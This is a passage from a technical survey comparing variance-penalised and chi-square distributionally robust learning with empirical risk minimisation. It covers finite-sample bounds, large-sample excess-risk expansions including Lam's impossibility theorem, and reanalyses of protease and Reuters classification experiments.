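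For some classes, such as those built from kernels, covering numbers are too large to be useful, so Duchi and Namkoong give a second version based on localised Rademacher complexity, which restricts the earlier measure to functions with a small second moment. This version multiplies the minimum over θ by 1 + 2√η. They regard the extra factor as negligible when the variance is large relative to the mean. In Maurer and Pontil's example, however, the best model has mean 1/2 and variance 0, so the factor adds √η to the bound. With ρ fixed, this term is of order 1/√n, so the bound loses the fast rate.

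### A median problem where ERM fails

Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem on which the robust solution provably beats ERM. Let X equal 1 or −1 with probability (1 − δ)/2 each, and 0 with probability δ. The learner chooses θ between −1 and 1, with loss |θ − X| − |X|. The expected loss is δ|θ|, so the best choice is the median, θ = 0.

ERM chooses 1 if more than half the sample equals 1, and −1 if more than half equals −1. Either mistake has an excess risk of δ. If δ = 1/√n, the number of 1s in the sample averages (n − √n)/2 with a standard deviation of about √n/2, so a majority of 1s requires a count only about one standard deviation above the mean. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for every n of 20 or more, ERM makes one of the two mistakes, and so has an excess risk of 1/√n, with probability at least 0.088. This probability approaches 0.32 as n grows.

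The paper sets ρ = 3 log n, or η = 6 log n/n, and bounds the robust solution's excess risk by 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. This rate is much better than ERM's. At n = 10,000, however, the bound is 0.041, and no θ in the allowed range has an excess risk above 0.01. The bound doesn't rule out any θ in that range until n exceeds about 326,000.

A direct calculation gives a much better result. For θ between 0 and 1, the loss is −θ when X = 1 and θ otherwise. If p is the share of 1s in the sample, the robust objective is

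θ · [1 − 2p + 2√η · √(p(1 − p))]

as long as the exactness condition holds. Its minimum is at θ = 0 unless p exceeds one half by at least √η · √(p(1 − p)), which is k standard errors when η = k²/n. The same holds for −1 on the other side. With only k = 2, a mistake becomes roughly a three-standard-deviation event, so the robust solution is exactly 0 in about 99.7% of large samples.

The example favours the robust method because the loss at θ = 0 is zero for every X, so the best model has no loss variance. Duchi and Namkoong arranged this by subtracting the best model's loss, |X|, from every loss, a setting they call "admittedly contrived". The subtraction changes the variances but doesn't affect ERM, since |X| doesn't depend on θ. With the plain loss |θ − X|, the variance at θ = 0 is δ(1 − δ), and the leading term of the robust guarantee becomes √(log n) · n^(−3/4), which is still better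 than ERM's rate. In practice, a learner couldn't do the subtraction without already knowing which model was best.

Ordinary penalties that pull θ towards 0 would also do well here. Duchi and Namkoong point out that adding a constant to all the data would remove their advantage but not the robust method's.

In another of Duchi and Namkoong's median problems, the parameter with constant loss is not optimal. Let X be 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, with loss |θ − X|. The best parameter is θ = 1, while θ = 0 always has a loss of 1 and so has an excess risk of δ. They use the problem to show that the robust solution is more conservative, because it seldom incurs the largest loss of 2.

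On average, though, the caution increases excess risk. At δ = 1/√n, ERM returns −1 in about 16% of samples, with an excess risk of 2δ each time, so its average excess risk is 0.32δ. With η = 4/n, the robust solution stays at 0 in about 84% of samples, and its average excess risk is 0.84δ.

### When ERM is already fast

In many problems, ERM's excess risk falls like 1/n without any penalty. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let Δ be the excess risk of the model ERM chooses, and let τ be the standard deviation of the difference between its loss and the best model's loss on the same example. Sampling error in the comparison is about τ/√n, so Δ is at most of that order. If τ² is at most a constant times Δ (a Bernstein condition), then Δ is at most of order √(Δ/n), and rearranging gives Δ at most of order 1/n. Strong convexity of the expected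 loss implies the condition. Nonparametric classes are generally too rich for this rate.

The precision of a comparison between two classifiers depends on the variance of the difference between their losses, but the penalty uses the variance of each loss separately. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of about 30% because the labels are noisy, and they disagree on 1% of examples. Each loss has variance 0.21, but the variance of the difference is at most 0.01. At n = 10,000, each error rate has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, but the difference between the error rates has a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, because most of the noise is common to both.

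*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) uses classification with noisy labels to illustrate that a small excess risk doesn't guarantee a small loss variance. Under a generalised Bernstein condition, it bounds ERM's excess risk by a term of order γ + 1/n, up to logarithms, where γ measures how much the learned model's loss can change when one training example changes. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the whole model class.

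Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust solution keeps the fast rate too. Suppose the losses are convex with slope at most G, and the expected loss rises by at least κ times the squared distance from a unique best parameter. The excess risk is then of order

(G²/κ) · (d log(n/d) + ρ)/n

with high probability. As long as ρ is at most of order d log(n/d), this matches the standard rate for ERM. A larger ρ slows convergence, and a fixed η, which makes ρ proportional to n, leaves a term that never vanishes. So robustness does no damage to the rate here, but there is no evidence of a gain. The large-sample comparison has to deal with a further cost, a bias in the robust solution.

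In the three-point median problem, the expected loss rises from its minimum with slope δ = 1/√n. ERM's rate is slow because this slope shrinks as the sample grows, which makes the problem harder at each sample size. If δ is instead fixed at 0.1, the probability that ERM makes a mistake at n = 10,000 is below 10⁻²⁰. ERM's error probability also falls very quickly with n for Maurer and Pontil's two models if ε stays fixed. Both examples show that ERM has no uniform guarantee better than 1/√n over a family of problems, even though it can be very fast on each problem in the family.

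### How rare a failure has to be

In *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) require the probability that a decision's true expected loss exceeds its estimate to shrink like e^(−a), where a may grow with the sample size n. Among all sufficiently smooth estimates that satisfy this requirement, they look for the one that adds least to the sample average in large samples. Which estimate that is depends on how a grows with n.

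| Allowed failure probability | Best estimate | Converges to the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n | m + √(2a/n) · s | Yes |
| Shrinks like e^(−rn) | Worst case over a KL ball of fixed radius r | No |
| Shrinks faster than exponentially | Largest possible loss | No |

The first row is the standard-deviation penalty with η = 2a/n. Setting a = log n makes the failure probability shrink like 1/n, and the penalty at n = 1,000 is then about 3.7 standard errors. The chi-square ball gives the same value when the exactness condition holds.

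A classifier with no errors in the sample shows why the penalty stops being enough in the second row. Its sample variance is zero, so the penalty adds nothing at any radius. But a classifier with true error rate q makes no errors on n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals e^(−rn) when q = 1 − e^(−r). This q is exactly the worst-case error rate over the KL ball of radius r. With r = 0.01 and n = 1,000, q is about 1%, and the chance of seeing no errors is about 1 in 22,000. The ball includes distributions with a positive error rate because Bennouna and Van Parys reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which allows weight on outcomes missing from the sample. They assume a known, finite set of possible outcomes.

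The same three estimates remain best when the guarantee must hold only for the decision that minimises the estimate. "Best" still means that the reported loss most closely matches the lowest achievable loss, not that the decision has the least excess risk. A learner who wants a trustworthy figure for budgeting has good reason to use the penalty here. For a learner who only wants a good decision, Bennouna and Van Parys cite Lam's result that ERM has the smallest optimality gap in large samples.

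### Rich classes need a different penalty

Duchi and Namkoong's bound for kernel classes leaves room for improvement. In one of their examples, a class of moderately smooth functions, the variance-dependent term is of order σ* · n^(−1/3), and the radius must shrink at the rate n^(−2/3) rather than 1/n.

Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, trace such losses to the standard way of measuring complexity near the best model, which uses a single number in place of the function that describes how sampling error grows with the second moment. Keeping the function gives a term of order √σ* · n^(−1/2) for a class this rich. With σ* = 0.1 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the old rate is 0.0046 and the new one is 0.0032. The ratio of old to new grows like n^(1/6).

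Their method uses one half of the data to roughly estimate the lowest achievable expected loss, and the other half to train the model with a penalty on squared deviations from that estimate. For a class this rich, the main part of the penalty is proportional to the fourth root of the mean squared deviation, rather than the square root used in the standard-deviation penalty. The exact identity for the chi-square ball therefore doesn't apply to this penalty and can't justify using the convex surrogate.

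For simpler classes, the bound again has a square-root rate. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) penalises a centred second moment and obtains an excess risk of order σ*√(d/n) for binary predictors of VC dimension d, a measure of complexity. The loss may also depend on an auxiliary quantity estimated from data, provided that the estimate converges faster than n^(−1/4).

### Comparing methods by their bounds

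Most comparisons between variance penalties and ERM use an upper bound for each. Duchi and Namkoong do so for linear regression with absolute error, where the noise is uniform between −B and B and independent of the inputs. The leading term of their robust bound is of order B√(d log n/n). A typical ERM bound has √(B² + BDG) in place of B, where D is the diameter of the coefficient set and G is the largest input length. The robust bound is smaller, and much smaller if the coefficient set is large.

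Neither bound is close to ERM's actual excess risk on this problem. A prediction that misses the true regression line by u, with |u| at most B, raises the expected absolute error by u²/(2B), so the expected loss is curved around its minimum. If no input is a linear combination of the others, classical large-sample theory then gives ERM an average excess risk of about Bd/(2n), which doesn't depend on D or G. With B = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0005, whereas B√(d log n/n) is 0.096 before multiplying by its unspecified constant. Duchi and Namkoong call their ERM bound "naive" and say that such bounds are not always sharp. Comparing the two bounds therefore can't establish that the robust method does better than ERM.

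To rank two methods on a problem, we need a lower bound on one method's error that exceeds an upper bound on the other's. The two-model example and the three-point median problem both have such a pair of bounds, but the researchers designed both problems for this purpose.

Newer work proves more lower bounds, but not for this comparison. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) studies how to achieve low excess risk within each of several overlapping groups. Under a Bernstein condition for a group, its upper bound falls like 1/(n · P), up to logarithms, where P is the group's share of the population, and its lower bounds have the same form. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 examples therefore gets roughly the same guarantee as it would from a separate sample of 100. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026)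 proves upper and lower bounds on the sample size needed for a nearly optimal worst-case loss. These bounds are useful for protecting against a shift, but they don't measure the expected loss on the original population.

*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) proves lower bounds for ERM in problems where the number of parameters grows in proportion to n. The standard upper bound on excess risk for a loss with curvature κ is of order 1/(κn). When κ is as small as n^(−3/2), some problems have a unique ERM solution whose excess risk doesn't shrink as n grows. This result would favour a variance penalty or a robust objective only if someone also proved that that method succeeds on the same problems.

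## Large-sample comparisons with ordinary training

Large-sample theory holds the learning problem fixed and lets n grow. It gives the leading term of each method's excess risk, so methods can be compared directly rather than through upper bounds. Suppose the expected loss has a single minimiser θ* in the interior of the parameter set, and is smooth there with a positive definite Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives). ERM's average excess risk is then C/n plus smaller terms, for some constant C. In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang call a method a first-order improvement if its excess risk falls at the same rate with a smaller C.

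### How far the penalty moves the solution

Let ḡ be the average of the n loss gradients at θ*. Each gradient has expectation zero there, so ḡ is pure sampling noise. Near θ*, the gradient of the average loss is about ḡ + H(θ − θ*), and ERM's solution is where this equals zero:

θ_ERM − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ.

The standard-deviation penalty adds √η times the gradient of s(θ). In a large sample that gradient is close to b, the gradient at θ* of the true standard deviation σ(θ) of the loss. Setting the new total to zero gives

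θ_rob ≈ θ_ERM − √η · H⁻¹b.

Minimising the worst case over a chi-square ball gives the same solution if the losses are bounded below, because the exactness condition then holds near θ* when η is small.

To this order, the shift is the same for every sample, so the solution varies no more from sample to sample than ERM's does. With η = k²/n, the shift is (k/√n) · H⁻¹b. ERM's random error also shrinks like 1/√n, so the shift never becomes negligible beside it. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same trade: the variance is optimal, but there is a bias that scales as √(ρ/n). The inverse Hessian is there because a given push moves the solution further in directions where the expected loss is flatter. (Lam and Wang quote a version of this expansion from Gotoh and colleagues with a plus sign, which would move the solution towards a higher loss variance.)

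The vector b equals Cov(ℓ, ∇ℓ)/σ, evaluated at θ*. It is zero when no small change in the parameters tends to raise high losses more than low ones.

One example is estimating the mean of a quantity with squared loss when the noise ε is exponential with mean 1, shifted down by 1 to have mean zero. The noise has variance 1, third moment 2 and fourth moment 9. Then H = 2, the loss variance is 9 − 1 = 8, and b = −2 × 2/√8 ≈ −1.41. The penalty therefore moves the estimate up by 0.71√η, towards the long upper tail where the largest losses are. At η = 4/n the shift is 1.41/√n, which is larger than the sample mean's standard error of 1/√n.

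### The extra excess risk

Near its minimum, the expected loss rises by half of (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*). ERM's error averages zero, so its product with the fixed shift also averages zero. With g for one example's gradient at θ*, this leaves

average excess risk ≈ (1/2n) · [E(gᵀH⁻¹g) + k² · bᵀH⁻¹b].

The first term is ERM's excess risk. The second is the excess risk that the penalty adds, which can't be negative. In the exponential example with k = 2, the penalty raises the excess risk from 1/n to 3/n.

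A penalty of k standard errors multiplies the leading term by at most 1 + k², or 5 when k = 2. The vector b is the average of g multiplied by the standardised loss, which has variance 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz bᵀH⁻¹b is at most E(gᵀH⁻¹g). Fitting the rate of an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood reaches this limit, because the loss minus its mean is an exact multiple of the gradient. This example is a simple case of the inefficiency that Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge for classical problems with a correctly specified model.

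In correctly specified least squares, b is zero if the noise ε is symmetric about zero at every x, where x is the vector of inputs. At the true coefficients, the loss is ε² and its gradient is −2xε, so b is proportional to the average of xε³. Symmetry makes the average of ε³ zero at every x, even if the noise variance changes with x. Raising the fitted line shrinks the large positive residuals and enlarges the large negative ones, and the two effects on the spread of the losses cancel. With skewed noise or a misspecified regression, b is generally not zero.

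### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves a much more general result, published in a journal in 2025. It covers any method with a tuning parameter λ that reduces to ERM at λ = 0, including common regularisers, DRO with neighbourhoods that shrink to the empirical distribution, and some Bayesian procedures. The main assumption is that the solution can be written as

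θ_λ − θ* = average of n independent mean-zero terms + λK + smaller terms,

where K is a fixed vector. For the standard-deviation penalty, λ is √η and K is −H⁻¹b. Lam also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed, that λ tends to zero, and that KᵀHK is not zero.

Under these conditions, no choice of λ beats ERM's excess risk (Lam's "optimality gap") in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance. This criterion compares the whole distribution of the gap over possible training samples. One gap is at least as good as another if its average is no higher after applying every nondecreasing convex function, such as the gap itself, its square, or the amount by which it exceeds some limit. Someone who wants a small gap and dislikes uncertainty about its size therefore has no reason to choose variance regularisation over ERM.

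The proof splits the other method's gap into three parts. Write Z for the large-sample limit of √n times ERM's error, and c for the limit of √n · λK. After multiplication by n, the gap is

½(Z + c)ᵀH(Z + c) = ½ZᵀHZ + ½cᵀHc + ZᵀHc.

The first part is ERM's gap and the second is a non-negative constant. The third has mean zero given ERM's gap, because Z and −Z are equally likely and give ERM the same gap, so it adds variability without lowering the average. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, c is zero and the methods perform equally well. If λ shrinks more slowly, n times the gap grows without limit.

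In the exponential example with k = 2, n times the gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41 under ERM, compared with 3 and 3.16 under the penalty. The probability that the gap exceeds 4/n rises from about 5% to 28%. The penalised estimate is still closer to the true value in about 24% of samples, those where the sample mean is well below the true value.

Because Z is normally distributed, a stronger result than Lam's theorem holds. By Anderson's inequality, a centred normal distribution puts at least as much probability on any symmetric convex region as the same distribution does after a shift. So in the limit, the gap is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold with the penalty as it would be without the penalty.

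### The spread of future losses

Gotoh, Kim and Lim reached what looks like the opposite verdict in their work on calibration. They found the same pattern out of sample as on the training data: a little robustness lowers the variance at first order but changes the mean only at second order. Both results follow from the same shift. Moving from θ* by −√η · H⁻¹b changes the two quantities by about

standard deviation: −√η · bᵀH⁻¹b, mean: +½η · bᵀH⁻¹b.

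For the exponential example with n = 1,000 and η = 0.004, the variance of future losses falls by 4.4%, from 8 to about 7.65, and their mean rises by 0.2%. That rise of 0.002 triples the average excess risk, which was 0.001 under ERM.

Lam's criterion also accounts for risk, but it measures how much the trained model's expected loss varies from one training sample to another, whereas Gotoh and colleagues measure how much the model's loss varies from one future example to another. A business that could be ruined by a single bad outcome may care about the second kind of variation. Someone who only wants the lowest expected loss has no reason, in this setting, to give up anything to reduce it.

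### A radius that does not shrink

Lam's theorem requires λ to vanish and K to matter, so it doesn't cover a fixed radius in a problem where b = 0. That is where Lam and Wang find first-order improvements. They write a modified solution as ERM's solution plus a multiple a of an average correction computed from the data. With one overall multiplier, the average excess risk changes by

½a²B + aC/n + ½a²D/n,

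plus smaller terms. Here B measures the squared bias of the correction, C its covariance with ERM's error, and D its variance, with each direction weighted by the curvature of the expected loss.

ERM's excess risk is of order 1/n, so a first-order improvement has to reduce it by an amount of that order. This requires three things:

- B must be zero. For DRO, this means that minimising the robust objective over the true distribution must still give θ*, although the value of the objective will differ.
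- C must not be zero, because a correction unrelated to ERM's error only adds noise.
- The multiplier a must not shrink as n grows, which for DRO means that the radius must not shrink either.

The best multiplier is then −C/D, and it lowers the excess risk by C²/(2Dn).

Lam and Wang compare this to control variates in simulation, where one estimates an average more precisely by subtracting a multiple of a correlated quantity whose average is known. For least squares with symmetric noise, the average cubed residual can serve as this quantity because its expectation at θ* is known to be zero, which is extra information that ERM does not use.

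The first condition can be hard to meet. For example, if a quadratic penalty pulls the parameters towards a guess θ₀, its bias disappears only if θ₀ equals θ*. When estimating a mean, giving a correct guess the same weight as the data cuts the excess risk by three quarters, but an incorrect guess with that weight leaves a bias that more data never removes.

The condition is also hard to meet for the chi-square ball. In the exponential example, a fixed radius of η = 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the excess risk however large n gets. ERM's total excess risk is already down to about 0.005 at n = 200.

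If a first-order improvement is impossible, tuning can achieve a gain of at most order 1/n². Lam and Wang's table gives the best radius η in these cases as order 1/n, but their formulas imply that √η should be of order 1/n, which makes η of order 1/n². The best choice may also be to reward spread instead of penalising it. For the exponential example, expanding the solution to the next order gives a best √η of about 1.41/n with the sign of the penalty reversed. This lowers the excess risk from 1/n to about 1/n − 1/n², a 1% reduction at n = 100.

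### Five kinds of noise

Lam and Wang apply their conditions to linear regression with squared and absolute loss. They allow both the usual pessimistic version, which minimises the largest expected loss in the chi-square ball, and an optimistic version, which minimises the smallest. As long as no weight has to be cut off at zero, the optimistic objective is m − √η · s. In 2024, Jiang and Xie proposed minimising the best case to deal with outliers.

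The published table shows whether the better of the two versions gives a first-order improvement. The formulas behind it also determine which version is better and how large the gain can be. The percentages below are reductions in ERM's leading term when the noise is independent of the inputs.

| Noise | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Pessimistic, 57% at η = 0.8 | Pessimistic, 67% at η = 1/3 |
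| Normal | No first-order gain | Pessimistic, 36% at η ≈ 0.57 |
| Laplace | Optimistic, 14% at η ≈ 0.0095 | No first-order gain |
| t with 10 degrees of freedom | Optimistic, 4% at η ≈ 0.004 | Pessimistic, 26% at η ≈ 0.35 |
| Shifted exponential | No first-order gain | No first-order gain |

For uniform noise, the table uses the largest radius at which the exactness condition holds.

To derive the squared-loss column, let σ² be the noise variance and μ₄ and μ₆ the mean fourth and sixth powers of the noise. For symmetric noise, a fixed radius adds a times the average of ε³ − 3σ²ε to the sample mean. The multiplier a is positive for the pessimistic version and negative for the optimistic one (at the radii used here). The average excess risk becomes

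(1/n) · [σ² + 2a(μ₄ − 3σ⁴) + a²(μ₆ − 6σ²μ₄ + 9σ⁶)].

Which sign of a can help depends on the middle term. For normal noise, μ₄ = 3σ⁴, so the term vanishes and any correction is harmful. For uniform noise, which has lighter tails, μ₄ is less than 3σ⁴ and a should be positive. For Laplace and t noise, which have heavier tails, a should be negative.

Using the wrong version can increase the excess risk. At η = 0.25, the pessimistic version raises it by 26% with normal noise and multiplies it by about 3.4 with Laplace noise.

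For absolute loss, ERM's estimate of a single location is the sample median. The robust version gives larger residuals more weight. As η rises to the exactness threshold, its estimate moves from the median to the sample mean, because the weights at the threshold are proportional to the absolute residuals. With normal noise the mean is more precise than the median, which accounts for the 36% gain. With Laplace noise no regular estimator is more precise than the median in large samples, so the robust version offers no gain. With t noise the best estimate is between the median and the mean.

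Squared loss behaves similarly. The weights at the threshold are proportional to the squared residuals, so the robust solution minimises the sum of the residuals' fourth powers, which suits uniform noise. The pessimistic version in effect replaces the training loss with one that grows faster, and the optimistic version with one that grows more slowly. These gains therefore have little to do with protection against a worst case. Someone who knows that the noise is symmetric and normal, and who is judged by absolute error, could simply fit least squares.

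Unlike the pessimistic version, the optimistic version gives the largest losses the lowest weights, so its exactness condition is η ≤ s²/(ℓ_max − m)², where ℓ_max is the largest loss. With 10,000 observations and Laplace noise, that threshold is typically around 0.003, so the table's radius of 0.0095 is usually too large for the optimistic results to be exact. Lam and Wang's proof for DRO assumes bounded losses, and their chi-square formula assumes that no weight is cut off at zero.

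When the weights must be non-negative, the optimistic version gives the most extreme residuals zero weight. Recalculating for Laplace noise under this constraint gives a larger gain, about 27% at η ≈ 0.11. However, the optimistic objective is generally not convex, so the right solution may be hard to find.

A similar problem arises with t noise. Lam and Wang require more than 4 degrees of freedom, but the formula for squared loss contains the sixth moment, μ₆, which is finite only with more than 6. Between 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, the correction has infinite variance unless the extreme weights are cut off.

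All of the gains depend on symmetry, and even slight asymmetry can cancel a small gain. For example, if the real noise has the same variance as the assumed Laplace noise but a skewness of 0.1, the optimistic correction has a permanent bias of about 0.0067 when σ² = 2. At roughly 6,300 observations the squared bias equals the whole 14% gain, and with more data ERM does better. Lam and Wang allow for nearly correct information, but only if its bias shrinks faster than 1/√n.

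### Problems without a smooth minimum

These results are consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's three-point median example, where the robust solution converges at a faster rate. The expected loss in that example has a kink at its minimum and no curvature on either side, so it has no Hessian there and the expansions above don't apply. The problem also becomes harder as the sample grows, whereas Lam's theorem concerns a single fixed problem.

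The theorem also doesn't cover Maurer and Pontil's choice between two isolated models, because the problem again changes with n and the learner can't move from one model to the other in small steps. Lam and Wang likewise leave costs that are linear in the parameters to future work, because ERM's excess risk may not be of order 1/n for such costs.

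## Simulations and classification experiments

In three experiments, Duchi and Namkoong compared ERM with minimising the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball. The large-sample results allow gains over ERM only in special problems, and the first experiment used one of these. The other two used real classification datasets, where the result of the comparison was harder to predict.

### A simulation in 50 dimensions

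The simulated loss is

½‖θ − v‖² + x·(θ − v),

where v is a fixed vector of length 5 and each of the 50 coordinates of the noise x is B or −B with equal probability. The expected loss is ½‖θ − v‖², so the best choice is θ = v. At that point the loss is zero whatever the noise, and everywhere else its standard deviation is B‖θ − v‖. A penalty on spread therefore pulls the learner towards the right answer from every direction. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge this advantage, and add that standard penalties would pull θ towards 0 instead.

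They set the radius using a formula from their finite-sample theory, aiming for 95% confidence. The table gives excess risks averaged over 1,200 repetitions at B = 10.

| n | η | ERM | Robust solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.0 | 4.15 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.042 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A short calculation explains these numbers. ERM misses v by the average of the noise vectors. Swapping the minimum over θ with the maximum over weights shows that the robust solution misses v by the noise vectors' shortest weighted average over all weights in the ball. Both statements assume that the solution lies inside the allowed parameter set. Equal weights always belong to the ball, so in this problem, unlike most real ones, the robust solution can't do worse than ERM in any sample, and a larger radius can't increase its error.

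From n = 500 onwards, the ball almost always contains a weighting that cancels the noise completely. The exact robust solution is then v, and the tiny numbers in the table are numerical error. At n = 100, Wendel's theorem implies that in about half of samples the 100 noise vectors lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, so no non-negative weights can cancel them. The direct penalty m + √η · s corresponds to weights that may be negative. Duchi and Namkoong did not run it, but at η = 13 it would return v in practically every sample. The surrogate therefore does worse at this sample size than the objective it replaces.

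The problem amounts to estimating a mean from observations that all lie at the same distance from it. If we write y = v − x for an observation, the loss equals ½‖θ − y‖² minus a constant, because every noise vector has the same length. With normal noise the distances would vary, and a shrinking radius would leave the leading term of ERM's excess risk unchanged, as in least squares with symmetric noise.

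The published average excess risks for ERM are also about a sixth of what the described design implies at nearly every setting. The design gives about 50B²/(2n), which is 25 at n = 100 and B = 10, but the published value is 4.15. The noise or the units in the code must have differed from the description, though this probably affected both methods alike.

### Protease data

The task is to predict whether HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins, will cut a given string of amino acids in the middle. The dataset has 50,960 features and 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 are positive. Duchi and Namkoong fitted logistic regressions, constraining the absolute values of the coefficients to sum to at most 100. They repeated this on 50 random splits, each with 5,931 training and 659 test examples.

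| ρ | η | Test logistic loss | Test error | Rare-class test error | Common-class test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 5.52% |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 4.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 4.50% |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 2.39% |

At the largest radius, the robust classifier made between five and six fewer mistakes than ERM on the roughly 136 positives in a test set, and about one more on the negatives. Almost two thirds of the improvement in overall error had already appeared at ρ = 100.

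The theory, however, concerns the expected value of the training loss, which rose at every radius. At ρ = 10,000 it was 78% higher than ERM's. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why the errors fell while the loss rose. A likely reason is that a learner that concentrates on the largest losses corrects some misclassified examples but makes less confident predictions on the easy ones. The easy examples are still classified correctly as long as their logistic loss stays below log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the average loss can rise while the number of errors falls.

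The training error also fell by more than half, whereas a regulariser usually gives up some fit to the training data in order to generalise better. The gap between training and test error widened from 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The gain came from fitting the training labels better, which suggests that the ERM baseline was underfitting them, perhaps partly because of the limit of 100 on the coefficients. Duchi and Namkoong also tried ERM with other limits, and found that the robust method with a limit of 100 did better except when ERM's limit was large. ERM with a looser constraint might therefore have achieved some of the improvement in the table.

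### Reuters documents

The second dataset contains 804,414 Reuters news documents, each labelled with one or more of four categories. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate logistic classifier for each category, using a tenth of the documents for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times. The rarest category, Economics, covers 15% of the documents. Recall is the share of true labels that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

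| ρ | η | Economics recall | Economics precision | Overall recall | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 67.6% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 70.4% | 87.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 76.8% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 93.1% | 91.2% |

At ρ = 100,000, the classifier correctly identified roughly 10,000 more of the test set's 108,000 Economics documents than ERM did, but it also produced about 3,900 more false positives. Raising ρ to 1,000,000 added only about 3,200 more correct identifications and about 16,000 more false positives. The average logistic loss rose, as it did with the protease data.

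This is better evidence than the protease result because the test sets are large. But lowering the threshold at which a classifier predicts a positive label can also raise recall at the expense of precision. The experiment doesn't include ERM with a lower threshold, so we can't tell how much of the Economics result depended on robust training.

### How large these radii are

Covering two standard errors of sampling error requires a radius of η = 4/n, or about 0.0007 for the protease training sets. The radius with the lowest error in the protease table is 5,000 times larger, and its penalty equals 141 standard errors. On Reuters, the penalty at ρ = 100,000 equals 447 standard errors. Every non-zero radius in both tables is at least 50 times 4/n.

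The finite-sample theorem requires larger radii than this, but it can't justify the radii used in the experiments either. Its version for linear models requires ρ to be of order d log n, which is over 440,000 for the protease data, and also requires ρ ≤ n. With more features than training examples, these two requirements conflict unless the unspecified constants are small. The headline protease result (ρ = 10,000 with n = 5,931) and the Reuters result (ρ = 100,000 with n ≈ 80,400) both violate the second requirement.

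These radii make more sense as protection against a real change in the population. At η = 3.4, the protease ball contains reweightings in which positives make up 95% of the data, compared with 21% in the sample. At η = 2.5, the share of Economics documents can rise from 15% to 71%. At η = 25, the worst case can put all its weight on less than 4% of the documents, which is more extreme than any change in the category shares. Such large neighbourhoods would be expected to improve performance on rare classes. The fall in overall error is more surprising, since the test sets had the original mix of classes.

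### Whether the two objectives were still equal

At radii like these, the robust objective may no longer equal the mean plus √η standard deviations, because some worst-case weights may have reached zero. Duchi and Namkoong report neither the standard deviation of the training losses nor the smallest loss, but for two of the three protease radii, the figures they do report are enough to determine whether the equality holds.

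Every misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.693. At ρ = 1,000 the classifier gets 4.5% of the training examples wrong and has a mean training loss of 0.178, so the standard deviation of the losses must be at least 0.112. Logistic losses are never negative, so the exactness threshold is at least (0.112/0.178)² ≈ 0.40. The radius is 0.34, which is below this threshold, so the two objectives are equal at the robust solution, assuming individual splits are close to the averages. At ρ = 100 the same calculation gives a much larger margin between the radius and the threshold.

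These two robust solutions therefore also minimise the standard-deviation penalty. Minimising that penalty directly could not have found a better solution at these radii, so running it as a control would have tested only the optimiser.

It is less clear whether equality holds at ρ = 10,000. Setting every coefficient to zero gives each example a loss of 0.693, so the minimised robust objective is at most 0.693. Given the mean training loss of 0.283, equality would then require every training loss to be at least 0.16, which means the classifier could not give the correct label a probability above 85% for any of the 5,931 training examples. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require the individual losses.

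By the same argument, equality for Reuters at ρ = 1,000,000 would require the mean loss to be within 0.03 of the smallest loss, which also seems unlikely. At ρ = 100,000, the published figures are consistent with equality either holding or failing. In these cases, penalising the variance directly could well have produced a different classifier, but nobody appears to have tried it on these data.

### The protease experiment repeated

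*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the protease experiment, mainly to test exponential tilting, the soft worst case for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It adds several baselines that the original lacked, including focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the model already classifies confidently, and a method that learns example weights using a balanced validation set. It also makes the problem harder by removing examples of the rare class until it is outnumbered 20 to 1, and by randomly reshuffling 30% of the labels.

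| Test accuracy (rare class / overall) | Original data | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1, 30% of labels reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2% / 93.4% | 50.3% / 88.8% | 24.0% / 83.1% |
| Chi-square worst case | 84.4% / 93.9% | 62.2% / 90.6% | 5.1% / 79.2% |
| CVaR | 84.4% / 93.7% | 62.1% / 90.6% | 25.2% / 83.4% |
| Learned weights | 84.1% / 93.4% | 80.0% / 90.4% | 53.2% / 85.6% |
| Focal loss | 83.4% / 93.7% | 80.6% / 91.8% | 56.5% / 89.0% |

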